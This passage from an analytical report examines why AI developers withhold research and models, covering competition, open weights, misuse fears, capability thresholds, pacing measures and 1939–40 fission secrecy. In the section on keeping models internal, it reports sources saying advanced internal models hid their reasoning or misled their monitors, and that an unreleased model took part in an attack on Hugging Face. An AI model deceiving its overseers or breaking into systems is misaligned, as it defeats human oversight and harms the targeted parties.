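If publishing helps a company hire, restricting publication should make hiring harder. Nolan reported figures from Zeki Data, which tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. DeepMind hired about 12 such people for every one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only two for every one who left in the third quarter of 2026. Its share of this kind of hiring in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 49 per cent in 2022–23 to 18.6 per cent in 2025–26. Zeki's researchers think the tighter publication rules may have weakened one of the laboratory's main attractions.

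The rules were probably not the main cause, however, because many who left went to companies that were also secretive. In the year to August 2026, 25 per cent of the people who left DeepMind went to Anthropic and 14 per cent went to OpenAI. Anthropic had said in 2024 that it withheld findings about capabilities for competitive reasons. In 2025 it hired 22 people for every one who left. DeepMind staff gave Nolan other reasons for the departures, including large cash offers, low morale and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they were listed.

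This suggests that R has become smaller relative to the other terms. A researcher who wants to work on the strongest models has few employers to choose from, and if all of them restrict publication, none loses much by it. Shares in a fast-growing company may also compensate researchers for not publishing. In the example above, if a month of lead is worth $20 million, R and C together would have to be 20 times larger to justify immediate publication.

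### Meta's move to closed models

Meta stayed open longer than the other large American developers. In February 2023 it announced a language model called Llama and shared the code and training details, but gave the weights only to approved researchers and officials. Somebody leaked the weights a week later. According to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Meta at first fought to take down the copies, but in July it released Llama 2 with weights that anybody could download. A year after the first release, Albergotti described the company as the lone outlier among the big developers.

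Meta could afford this because it made its money from advertising. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, argued in an open letter in July 2024 that releasing Llama did not reduce Meta's revenue because selling access to models was not its business. In the rule's terms, v was low. C was potentially high, because people had downloaded Llama models nearly 350 million times by 2024 and built many variants of them.

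In 2025 and 2026 Meta moved from open weights to closed models. Zuckerberg had signalled the change in July 2025, when he wrote that the company would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source" because of new safety concerns. The public evidence doesn't show whether safety or competition mattered more.

Meta's change fits poorly with the idea that companies become secretive to protect a lead. Meta had little lead to protect, because open models such as Llama tended to be behind the best closed ones. But a company can also profit from being the only seller of its own model, even if other companies have better ones. If Meta expected to earn more this way, it had a reason to keep the weights private.

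The benefits of openness may also have shrunk as other developers gave away more. Over six months in 2026, Alibaba's Qwen models had more than 3 billion downloads on Hugging Face, compared with 418 million for Google's open models and 227 million for Meta's (Zhang 2026, *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot*). Meta had already begun to close its models by then, so the gap could be a result of that change as much as a cause. The raw counts also include automatic downloads.

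### Why Chinese developers publish

The most obvious exceptions are Chinese companies. In January 2025 DeepSeek released the weights of R1, a model that reasons through a problem before it answers, and described in a paper how it had trained the model to do this with reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good answers). Rivals could learn from both the weights and the paper. Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba have also released strong models with open weights. If competition causes secrecy, these companies should be secretive too, since they compete with each other and with American companies.

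One explanation is that followers have no lead to lose. If OpenAI and Anthropic already know how to do what DeepSeek has just done, DeepSeek loses little to them by publishing a paper on it, and both s and d are small. This explanation works less well for competitors at DeepSeek's level or behind it, such as Moonshot, which could learn from the paper even if OpenAI could not.

The companies also gain a lot from openness. Webster (2026) writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that these models attract customers because they are cheaper and because customers can adapt them and run them on their own machines. Customers abroad who would hesitate to send their data to a Chinese company can run the model themselves. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* links the popularity of DeepSeek and Qwen to the position of Chinese companies under trade restrictions. In October 2026,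 an AI investor quoted in Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Models Gain Ground Overseas as Open Source Challenges US Rivals* said that open models could shift market share and future revenue away from American companies with closed models.

Alibaba also sells cloud computing, so it can profit when people use Qwen even if they pay nothing for the weights.

Being behind competitors is not enough to make a company open. Neither xAI nor Midjourney was clearly ahead of its competitors in 2025, yet both scored very low on that year's Transparency Index. Companies that are behind seem to publish when they benefit from wide use of their models, and when customers would otherwise choose a better-known company.

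A better test would come if a Chinese developer took the lead. If it then stopped publishing its methods and weights, that would support the explanation that developers become secretive when they lead. If it kept publishing them, the benefits of wide use or government encouragement would look more important.

### Have Chinese developers started to hold back?

Since DeepSeek's release in January 2025, observers have repeatedly predicted that China would become more closed, but Webster noted in August 2026 that the open releases had continued. A month later, *Chinese tech firms deepen open source push amid AI pacing debate* (Jing, 2026) reported that Chinese companies were pressing ahead with open-source tools while American executives were warning that AI development might need to slow down. In July, *China's GenAI race shifts to open source ecosystems* (Wang, 2026) had described Moonshot's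 new Kimi K3 model as part of the same strategy.

There is some evidence of a short delay. *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Alibaba began selling access to Qwen3.8-Max, its most powerful model, on 3 August 2026 and said it would release the weights the following week. A week is too short to protect much of a lead, but it lets a company be the only seller while interest is highest. The plan was more open than Alibaba's earlier practice, because the company had not released the weights of some earlier Max models, including Qwen3-Max in 2025.

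Alibaba also promised the weights of a much smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B. By 3 November the programmer Simon Willison (2026) was writing about running it on his laptop, so Alibaba kept that promise. Qwen3-Max shows that a Chinese company may keep its best model to itself while releasing others, but the reports up to October 2026 do not show a general switch to this practice.

The Chinese government could change this regardless of what the companies want. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source, but also for keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster concluded that China had not yet decided how to balance the two.

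### OpenAI's return to open weights

OpenAI moved back toward openness in 2025. Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (2025) discussed whether the company's move away from openness had been unnecessary and perhaps bad for business, and Altman hinted that open models were coming. In August OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2.

This fits the rule, because gpt-oss was not OpenAI's best model. GPT-5, which came out the same week, stayed closed. By then several companies were giving away fairly strong models. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* cites two studies which found that open models cost customers 70 to 90 per cent less to use than equally capable closed ones. A company can't earn much from selling a model when similar ones are that cheap, so it loses little by giving the model away, and doing so may attract developers who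 later pay for its stronger model. Google similarly releases its Gemma models openly but keeps its main Gemini models closed.

With GPT-4, OpenAI stopped explaining how it trained its best models, and it did not start again when it published the weights of gpt-oss. A forecaster should also check how far an open model is behind the company's best one before treating its release as a sign of greater openness.

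### How long secrets last

Withholding a paper protects a lead only if the information doesn't get out another way. In 2017 Bostrom described staff and interns moving between companies as an important way for ideas to spread. Examples are now easy to find. Noam Shazeer, an author of the Transformer paper and a leader of Google's Gemini project, moved to OpenAI in June 2026. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, moved to Anthropic at almost the same time. Dean, who told Google's researchers in 2023 to stop sharing, left in August 2026 to start a company. According to Nolan, 13 of the second AlphaFold paper's 29 named authors have left DeepMind.

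Even a low rate of departures can end a secret quickly if many people know it. If 50 people understand a training method and each has a 1 per cent chance of moving to a competitor in any month, the chance that at least one moves within six months is about 95 per cent (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If only ten people know the method, the chance is about 45 per cent (1 − 0.99⁶⁰). A company can therefore protect a secret by telling fewer employees, but this makes it harder for employees to build on each other's work.

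Trade secret law forbids people to take confidential methods to a new employer, but it can't stop them from remembering which approaches failed, and that knowledge alone can save a competitor months. If departing employees would end a six-month lead after three months anyway, the expected cost of publishing immediately falls by half, from $60 million to $30 million in the example where a month of lead is worth $20 million. The company would still withhold the paper, because it would gain only $3 million by publishing.

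Secrecy still seems to have preserved some leads. Hooker pointed out to Hemmadi in 2024 that models that handle images as well as text appeared after companies had begun to share less. Closed models of this kind were well ahead of open ones, while the gap was smaller for language models, which companies had started to develop when they were publishing more. The cost of the data or other factors could explain the difference, but it is what one would expect if withholding research helps companies keep a lead.

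AI may give researchers a new reason for secrecy, because it makes small hints more useful. The mathematician Terence Tao argued in September 2026, in a passage quoted by Willison, that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a massive AI-powered effort to solve it. Others may finish before the original project has time to develop. He warned that researchers may now have an incentive to stop sharing promising directions, which would reverse centuries of open science. He did not show that mathematicians had already stopped sharing.

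If AI can quickly turn a hint into a result, a company that reveals a hint faces a higher s, the chance that competitors benefit. This matters most for unfinished work, because a competitor could take the whole result and the credit for it. But if AI also helps competitors find finished results independently, the company's lead will be short whether or not it publishes, so it has less reason for a long embargo. Companies might therefore become more secretive about what they are working on while publishing completed results fairly soon.

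## How fear of misuse and capability thresholds lead developers to withhold

OpenAI left the methods out of the GPT-4 report partly for safety reasons, including the fear that published research will help people do harm. This fear can lead even a developer with nothing to sell to keep its research secret. Since 2023, the frontier developers have also published safety frameworks that list dangerous abilities and promise certain precautions once a model has them. Those precautions concern the models themselves and don't include withholding research papers.

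### When withholding prevents harm

The argument for withholding a piece of research has four premises:

1. The information would help attackers.
2. It would help them more than it would help defenders.
3. Attackers would not soon find it themselves.
4. Withholding it would actually keep it from them.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, examined when the first three are true. They asked only whether publishing research increases or decreases deliberate misuse. They left out the other benefits of publication, such as scientific progress and economic growth, so research that somewhat increases misuse could still be worth publishing.

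The first premise fails if attackers can't use what they read. They may not understand it, or may lack the money, equipment or skills to apply it. The people who gain most from a publication are skilled enough to use the result but not to discover it, a range that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". This range varies with what is released: original ideas help highly skilled people, code helps less skilled people who couldn't write it from the paper, and model weights help people who can't afford to train a model. A developer that publishes a paper without code or weights therefore hinders amateurs, but does little to stop a government with good programmers.

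The second premise depends on how easily defenders can respond. In computer security, publishing a flaw often helps them, because programmers can usually write a patch within weeks and many computers install it automatically. Other weaknesses are much harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and the only complete remedy was to replace the lock system. Publishing the design of a centrifuge for enriching uranium helps a country build a bomb without helping anyone defend against one.

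Shevlane and Dafoe thought that AI misuse, like a flaw in physical locks, was often harder to fix than a flaw in software. Criminals had already used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone, and no patch can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Software that detects AI output helps only partly. Researchers at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news, to study such fakes. When they removed the articles that their detector could recognise, the rest were harder to detect unless the detector could train on many of them. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, but they reasoned from examples and did not measure how often this happens.

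The third premise fails if attackers would find the information themselves, get it from each other or read it in another paper. Shevlane and Dafoe would ignore the last possibility. They want researchers to ask what the whole field should do, because otherwise each of ten laboratories could justify publishing by saying that the other nine will. This is a sensible way to set a rule for a field, but a laboratory that withholds its work protects nobody if the other nine publish.

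Defenders might also find the information themselves. When the main defender is a company such as Facebook, which employs many AI researchers, publication may help defenders less than it first seems.

The fourth premise is rarely true for long, because staff change jobs, files leak and other people repeat the work. Withholding usually gives defenders extra time, and its value depends on how they use it. The table gives three invented examples. "Exposure" is the number of months in which attackers know about a weakness and defenders have no remedy.

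| Weakness | Months to develop a remedy | Months until attackers find it | Exposure if published at once | Exposure if defenders hear first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in a program | 1 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Trust in familiar voices | 36 | 6 | 36 | 30 |
| New way to make a virus | 36 | 60 | 36 | 0 |

A developer that tells nobody about a finding that could be misused may delay attacks, but defenders start work on a remedy only when the first attack happens. They are then exposed for as long as if the developer had published at once, or longer if they don't notice the attack. Fear of misuse is therefore usually a reason to tell defenders privately. Complete silence makes more sense when no remedy is possible, as with the design of a nuclear weapon, or when the defenders are likely to leak the information.

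### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

The first big public argument about this in AI began on 14 February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters and wrote unusually fluent text for its time. OpenAI published a paper about it but withheld the weights, because it feared that people would mass-produce fake news, product reviews and comments. It then released larger and larger versions:

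- February: 124 million parameters
- May: 355 million
- August: 774 million
- November: 1.5 billion

OpenAI called its limited release of GPT-2 "an experiment in responsible disclosure". In computer security, responsible disclosure means telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. Critics used the same comparison against OpenAI. Aaron Gokaslan, then a master's student at Brown University, told Shevlane and Dafoe that disclosure of software flaws is often delayed by only about a month. But nobody could write a patch for GPT-2, so it was unclear how long a delay should last or what would end it.

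In August 2019 Gokaslan and another Brown student, Vanya Cohen, published their own version of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which they had trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. They wanted to show that an attacker could easily do the same, which would make it pointless to publish only part of the work.

Two students reproduced GPT-2 about six months after OpenAI announced it, which showed that the third premise was weak for the model's weights. It did not show that withholding never works, because the students depended on the main ideas, which OpenAI had published. As Shevlane and Dafoe point out, many people may be able to recreate a model from a paper even if very few could have had the original idea. The six-month delay might also have been useful if defenders had been able to use the time.

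When OpenAI released the full model on 5 November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Its outside partners had found that people considered the model's text convincing, and that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95 per cent of the text from the largest version, but the company thought the detector was too unreliable to use alone.

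The lack of observed misuse has at least three possible explanations. The model may not have been useful enough to attackers, the delay may have helped, or misuse may have gone unnoticed. OpenAI's experiment had no comparison group, so it could not show which explanation was right. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI's delay because he thought such models were not dangerous. He later accepted that they were dangerous, but argued that this made openness more important, because researchers need access to a model to develop defences against it.

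### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2018 policy

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that is much smaller than OpenAI, has worked since the 2000s on the risk of losing control of highly capable AI. In November 2018, three months before the GPT-2 announcement, MIRI went further than OpenAI would. Its executive director, Nate Soares, announced that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep most new results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit for safety.

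MIRI was less worried about criminals than about other AI developers. It thought a better understanding of how intelligent systems work might help others build powerful AI before anyone knew how to make it safe. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that their framework can also cover such cases, with careless users in place of attackers. Soares also said that researchers would think more freely if they didn't have to consider whether each idea was safe to share.

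MIRI had no product to protect, so its policy is good evidence that concern about harm can cause withholding even without competitive pressure, but much weaker evidence that the withholding prevented harm. In late 2020 MIRI reported that the main research it had been keeping private had made less progress than it had hoped, and that it was moving away from that research. Outsiders can't judge whether the unpublished results would have helped anyone build dangerous AI, or whether outside critics would have found the problems with the research sooner.

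### What capability thresholds cover

A developer that decides case by case can usually find a reason to publish or release something valuable. Capability thresholds are meant to limit this freedom. The developer names a dangerous ability in advance, tests each new model for it, and promises to take precautions if the model has it. The precautions can cover the model's release, its security inside the company, or both.

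In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced states develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also split its threshold for AI research into two levels. A model reached the lower level if it could "fully automate entry-level AI research work", and the higher level if it could dramatically speed up progress in AI.

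Anthropic's 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy* set out when the company "may deploy or store a model". That wording covers using the model and keeping its weights, which thieves might steal, but not publishing a paper about how Anthropic trained it.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability levels. A model at the High level must have sufficient safeguards before it is deployed, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model is Critical for cybersecurity if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

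Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Its September 2025 framework covers abilities such as helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out cyberattacks and speeding up AI research. Its precautions are security against theft of model weights and safety reviews before deployment. For some abilities, the reviews also cover large-scale use inside Google.

| Framework | Does it restrict release? | Does it restrict security or internal use? | Does it restrict research papers? |
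|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Yes | Yes, including storage of the weights | No |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Yes, from the High level | Yes, including development at the Critical level | No |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Yes | Yes, including some large internal deployments | No |

More recent documents have a similar focus. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes how the company contains models during research, tests and monitors them during internal deployment, and protects against misuse by outside users.

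Thresholds can still affect publication indirectly. A company that spends heavily to stop a hostile state from stealing its weights would undo some of that work if it published a complete recipe for training the same model, because a state with its own chips and data could then train the model without the weights. None of the frameworks requires a company to withhold the recipe for this reason, but doing so would be reasonable, and it would also suit a company that wanted to hide the recipe from competitors.

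Developers may still release a model that crosses a threshold. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* notes that several companies had said they needed safeguards to reduce biological risks enough to release their models. In these cases, the threshold led the companies to release their models with more protection.

Developers can also change their safety policies. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0, which dropped the automatic pause. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August 2026, after its Astra model had come close to the Critical level for cybersecurity. A forecaster who expects a threshold to trigger a certain response should therefore check which version of the framework will be in force.

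### Restricted access to models with strong cyber abilities

Cybersecurity was the first area in which OpenAI rated a model Critical, its highest level of danger. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during a security test. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* linked the company's plans for stronger monitoring and security to this incident and to early evidence about its model Astra. Constantin reported that the new monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing needed. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold, and it then released the model with stronger safeguards.

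Anthropic kept tighter control over its strongest cyber models, and allowed only vetted people and organisations to use Claude Mythos 5.1 directly.

The four premises make a fairly good case for restricting access in this way. A model that finds software flaws helps both attackers and defenders, but an attacker needs only one unpatched flaw, while a defender has to find and patch many. If defenders get the model first, they can start before attackers do. They can have a lot to fix. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*.

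Both companies also published a good deal about these dangers, Anthropic in its system cards and OpenAI in its announcement about Astra. Worries about misuse therefore led them to restrict access to a model while telling the public more about what it could do.

### The debate over keeping future models internal

By November 2026 some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that restricted access would be enough. More than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates told Mills that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. Some people wanted to keep future frontier models for internal deployment only, and others thought the companies should stop training new models entirely.

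The concern covered the models' own behavior as well as misuse by customers. According to the sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or misled the people monitoring them about it. Keeping such a model inside the company prevents outsiders from misusing it but does not stop the model from doing harm. An unreleased model had been involved in the attack on Hugging Face, for example. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

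The anonymous sources described a debate rather than a decision. Several employees feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety and release the models anyway.

Mills reports that some people favor a middle course, in which companies would keep their strongest models internal but could sell products based on them for science, mathematics or business. Customers would get some of the benefits without direct access to the models. How much they learned about the models would depend on what the companies chose to publish.

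### Anthropic's measures of 30 November

Anthropic's chief executive announced several delays six days later. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argued that AI companies should slow down enough to develop the technology safely, but that stopping altogether was neither feasible nor desirable. Press reports mixed up some of the measures, which concern different stages of a model's life:

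- Training: Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first main stage of training, of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.
- Public release: it paused the general release of new frontier models until it had improved its misuse classifiers, which are programs that detect dangerous requests.
- Internal deployment: it delayed full internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.
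- AI research: as an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research that aims to make future models more capable.

Anthropic delayed training by six weeks and paused model releases with no fixed end date. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, incorrectly described the six weeks as a delay to a model's release. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees from model-building teams to safety and security work, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

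None of these measures stops Anthropic from publishing research. Amodei describes publishing as part of the company's strategy, because competitors can adopt safety techniques they read about, and the public can use detailed risk analyses to oversee the industry. The measures are therefore evidence that Anthropic was withholding models, but not that it had begun keeping any kind of research secret.

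Critics thought the delays were too short. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. In the group's model, the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because other research continues during the delay. A 14-day wait for every new model would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Both figures are very uncertain, and Lifland thinks the first is slightly too low. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström wrote that the 14-day offer was so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless.

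### Why a company might keep a model that speeds up AI research

A company may also want to keep a model to itself because the model is good at AI research. Selling access would bring in revenue, but some of the buyers would be competitors, who could use the model to speed up their own research and catch up.

Suppose a model lets a company do 18 months of research in a year. If the company keeps the model to itself and its competitors continue at their old pace, it gains six months of lead. If it sells the model and competitors use it equally well, they speed up too and the company gains no lead. If sales would bring in $3 billion of profit over the year, keeping the model is worth more than selling it when a month of lead is worth more than $500 million ($3 billion ÷ 6).

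If each month of lead were worth $20 million, a six-month lead would be worth only $120 million, too little to justify withholding, and the company should sell. The lead could be worth much more if it keeps growing. A faster researcher can build a better model, which can then speed up research on its successor, a process called recursive self-improvement. A company that expected this might value an early lead at many times its first-year profit from that lead.

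The advantage shrinks if competitors have similar models. Selling the model also brings in user feedback and money for more chips, both of which help research. A company might therefore sell a weaker version, or sell the full model only after using it internally for a few months. To outsiders, either choice could look like caution.

If a company keeps a model to itself because it speeds up AI research, it has little reason to publish a paper explaining how competitors could train one. Fear of misuse is another reason to withhold the method, since it would also help careless developers and hostile states. Competitive motives and fear of misuse are therefore hardest to separate when the subject is AI research.

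A waiting period works against the commercial motive, because the company can't use its new model just when the model would give it the greatest lead. Amodei proposed that the law require all frontier companies to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days at first. This would put each company at less of a disadvantage than waiting alone.

### Separating fear of misuse from competition

Fear of misuse and fear of competition can each lead a company to withhold the same information. For example, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the computing used in training is one of the subjects on which companies disclose least. Knowing the amount is useful mainly to those who can afford to train a similar model, which includes every large competitor but not most criminals. A hostile state might also benefit, so fear of misuse could play a part, but competition is the likelier explanation.

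A developer's actions are usually better evidence of why it withheld research than its stated reasons. One useful test is whether it tells the people who could reduce the harm. A company that fears misuse has a reason to warn defenders privately, including competitors whose products have the same weakness, while a company protecting a trade secret has a reason to tell nobody. Anthropic and OpenAI told US agencies about their encryption findings months before the public heard of them, which fits a fear of misuse better. If Google DeepMind did hold back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, whether it told OpenAI would be important evidence of its motive.

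Another test of whether a developer is secretive because of misuse or competition is whether it withholds things that have no market value. MIRI did, and it had no competitors. An AI company might similarly withhold a list of questions that make models explain how to grow a dangerous virus, which would be worth little to a rival. Fear of misuse is the likelier motive if a company publishes the methods behind its products but withholds work on dangerous subjects, and competition is likelier if it does the opposite.

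How a developer uses the information or model it withholds can also indicate its motive. If a company considers a model too dangerous to sell but immediately gives it to all its researchers, it may fear misuse by outsiders, or it may want to keep an advantage. If it also limits its own staff's use, as Anthropic did with one frontier model, the commercial explanation becomes less likely. When the developer stops withholding can be just as informative, because fear of misuse should ease once defenders have a remedy, whereas a commercial secret loses its value once competitors catch up.

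A costly decision is normally a sign of sincerity, but the cost can be hard to measure. Nolan reported that Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement of 30 November. Investors may have liked the caution, or they may have been reacting to something else. In September, Karpf (2026) had pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race while its chief executive was calling for everyone to slow down. A slowdown that binds all companies can help the leader keep its position.

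Anthropic's reputation for safety also helps it hire. Amodei writes that many recruits joined because of a responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He wants to give competitors a commercial reason to copy these practices. If this works, a company could be cautious because caution is profitable, and its motives would be mixed even if everyone involved were honest about them.

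The tests are most useful for decisions that hurt the company commercially and that outsiders can check. Private warnings are hard to check, so a company that has warned defenders may look the same as one that has told nobody. Forecasters may have to wait until the defenders confirm they received a warning or a remedy appears.

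## Agreement among scientists: nuclear physics, 1939 to 1946

OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute each decided alone what to withhold. In 1939 a few physicists took on the harder task of asking scientists in several countries to stop publishing research on nuclear fission, the splitting of an atom's nucleus, before any law required it. Their first attempt failed within weeks because one laboratory refused to join. By the summer of 1940, however, American journals had almost stopped printing important fission research, and in 1946 Congress made secrecy a legal requirement.

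### Szilard's appeal and the refusal from Paris

In 1933, five years before anyone discovered fission, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard realised that if a neutron (one of the particles in a nucleus) could make an atom release two more particles, those could act on other atoms, and the resulting chain reaction might power a bomb. In 1935 he suggested to the head of physics at Oxford that researchers share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. According to *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976), leading British physicists disliked the secrecy and thought the reaction was unworkable. They were right that the mechanisms Szilard was then considering would not work. In an interview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (Grace, *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, 2014), the historian Alex Wellerstein calls Szilard half crank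 and half visionary, and sees no good reason why anyone should have believed him in 1934.

News of fission reached Szilard in New York in January 1939. Physicists now knew that neutrons could split uranium, but not whether the splitting released more neutrons. A chain reaction depends on how many further fissions each fission causes on average. At an average of 0.9, 100 fissions lead to only about 35 in the tenth generation, and the reaction dies out. At 1.1, they lead to about 260, and the reaction keeps growing. Many neutrons escape or are absorbed by other atoms, so each fission has to release well over one neutron to sustain the reaction.

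Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep such work secret. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing down an unlikely danger, while Szilard thought it meant preparing for it.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led a group in Paris. He explained that fission might make a bomb possible, and said he would send a cable if the Americans agreed to stop publishing. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Paris. He said he was studying fission, as he thought every nuclear laboratory was, but did not mention secrecy. When weeks passed without a cable, the French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March they published evidence that fission releases neutrons.

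The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. A few days later Szilard and Edward Teller pressed Fermi to have the journal hold the papers. He still disagreed, but went along with the majority. When the French paper appeared, Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission.

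On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a detailed plan. Physicists would still submit their papers to journals to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, and a group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington agreed to withhold future papers. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, went along with the plan although he doubted that fission could cause a devastating explosion.

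The French replied in early April that the proposal was reasonable but came too late. An American press release had wrongly stated that the Carnegie group had already observed the neutrons the French had found. The Carnegie group had seen a different and harmless kind, which appears seconds after fission. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (Smyth, 1945), the American government's official account of the bomb project, instead attributes the refusal to a letter in the *Physical Review* submitted before all the Americans had joined.

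A correction might not have changed the answer, because the French had other reasons to refuse. Joliot-Curie believed in open science, and his group doubted that everyone would keep to the agreement or that private copies would stay out of Germany. They also wanted money to develop nuclear power, which would be harder to get if somebody else announced the discoveries first. As far as they knew, the only people behind the plan were two refugees on the fringes of Columbia's scientific community. Weart thinks the French might have taken the plan more seriously if Fermi or Bohr had written.

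On 22 April the Paris group published its estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany then alerted their governments, and some in the Soviet Union may have done so for the same reason.

### Why one refusal defeated the plan

Only the Paris and Columbia groups were doing this neutron experiment in early 1939, but the French and Fermi both believed that many others were too. A group that expects someone else to publish the same result soon has little reason to delay its own paper, because it would lose the credit without keeping the result secret.

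The plan also needed everyone to agree. If seven laboratories decided independently and each had a 90 per cent chance of agreeing, all seven would agree only about 48 per cent of the time (0.9⁷). In practice the decisions depended on each other, which made a single refusal more damaging. Eugene Wigner, another of Szilard's friends, warned a British colleague that American scientists, though willing to cooperate, could lose out if scientists elsewhere published.

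Szilard argued that the Americans should withhold their papers even if the French did not. He reasoned that Joliot-Curie would eventually have to agree to secrecy, because the Americans could read his results while he could not read theirs. Nobody tested this idea. Fermi and Szilard had left the decision to George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, who concluded after the French refusal that secrecy was hopeless, and the *Physical Review* printed the papers.

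### How American physicists closed the field in 1940

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission. American scientists mostly continued. The government had set up a small uranium committee, but it left secrecy to the physicists. At a meeting in April 1940, an admiral suggested that they censor themselves as they thought necessary.

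In February Szilard had already sent the *Physical Review* a long paper on how to build a nuclear reactor and asked the journal not to print it until further notice. He persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to hold back his doctoral thesis, which was already in proof. He also told the committee that young physicists who gave up publications should get something in return, perhaps extra pay. In May he persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element that could also undergo fission. That element, plutonium, was later used in the bomb dropped on Nagasaki.

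These requests worked only when Szilard knew about a paper and could reach its author in time. On 15 June 1940 the *Physical Review* published a letter by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley, who had observed the first step of the process that Turner described. They had not seen the connection with fission, so they would have published even if they had been willing to withhold dangerous work. Scientists as far away as Britain protested the publication.

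Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had by then found a better method. He was a member of the National Research Council, a body that advised the government on science, and he proposed that it review papers before journals printed them. Smyth dates the proposal to a meeting in April 1940 and Weart to about the beginning of June. The council formed a committee for all fields of possible military interest, and Breit ran its subcommittee on uranium. The procedure had four steps:

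1. A journal editor who received a doubtful paper sent it to Breit, directly or through the main committee's chairman.
2. Breit usually circulated it by post to the other five members, who included Pegram and Wigner.
3. The members decided whether the journal should publish it.
4. Breit told the editor, who printed the paper or held it.

Withheld papers still went to a limited number of people working on the subject. Cooperation with the committee was voluntary but, according to Smyth, universal. Weart writes that within a few weeks Breit had imposed total censorship on American fission research, about a year and a half before the United States entered the war.

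### What had changed since the first attempt

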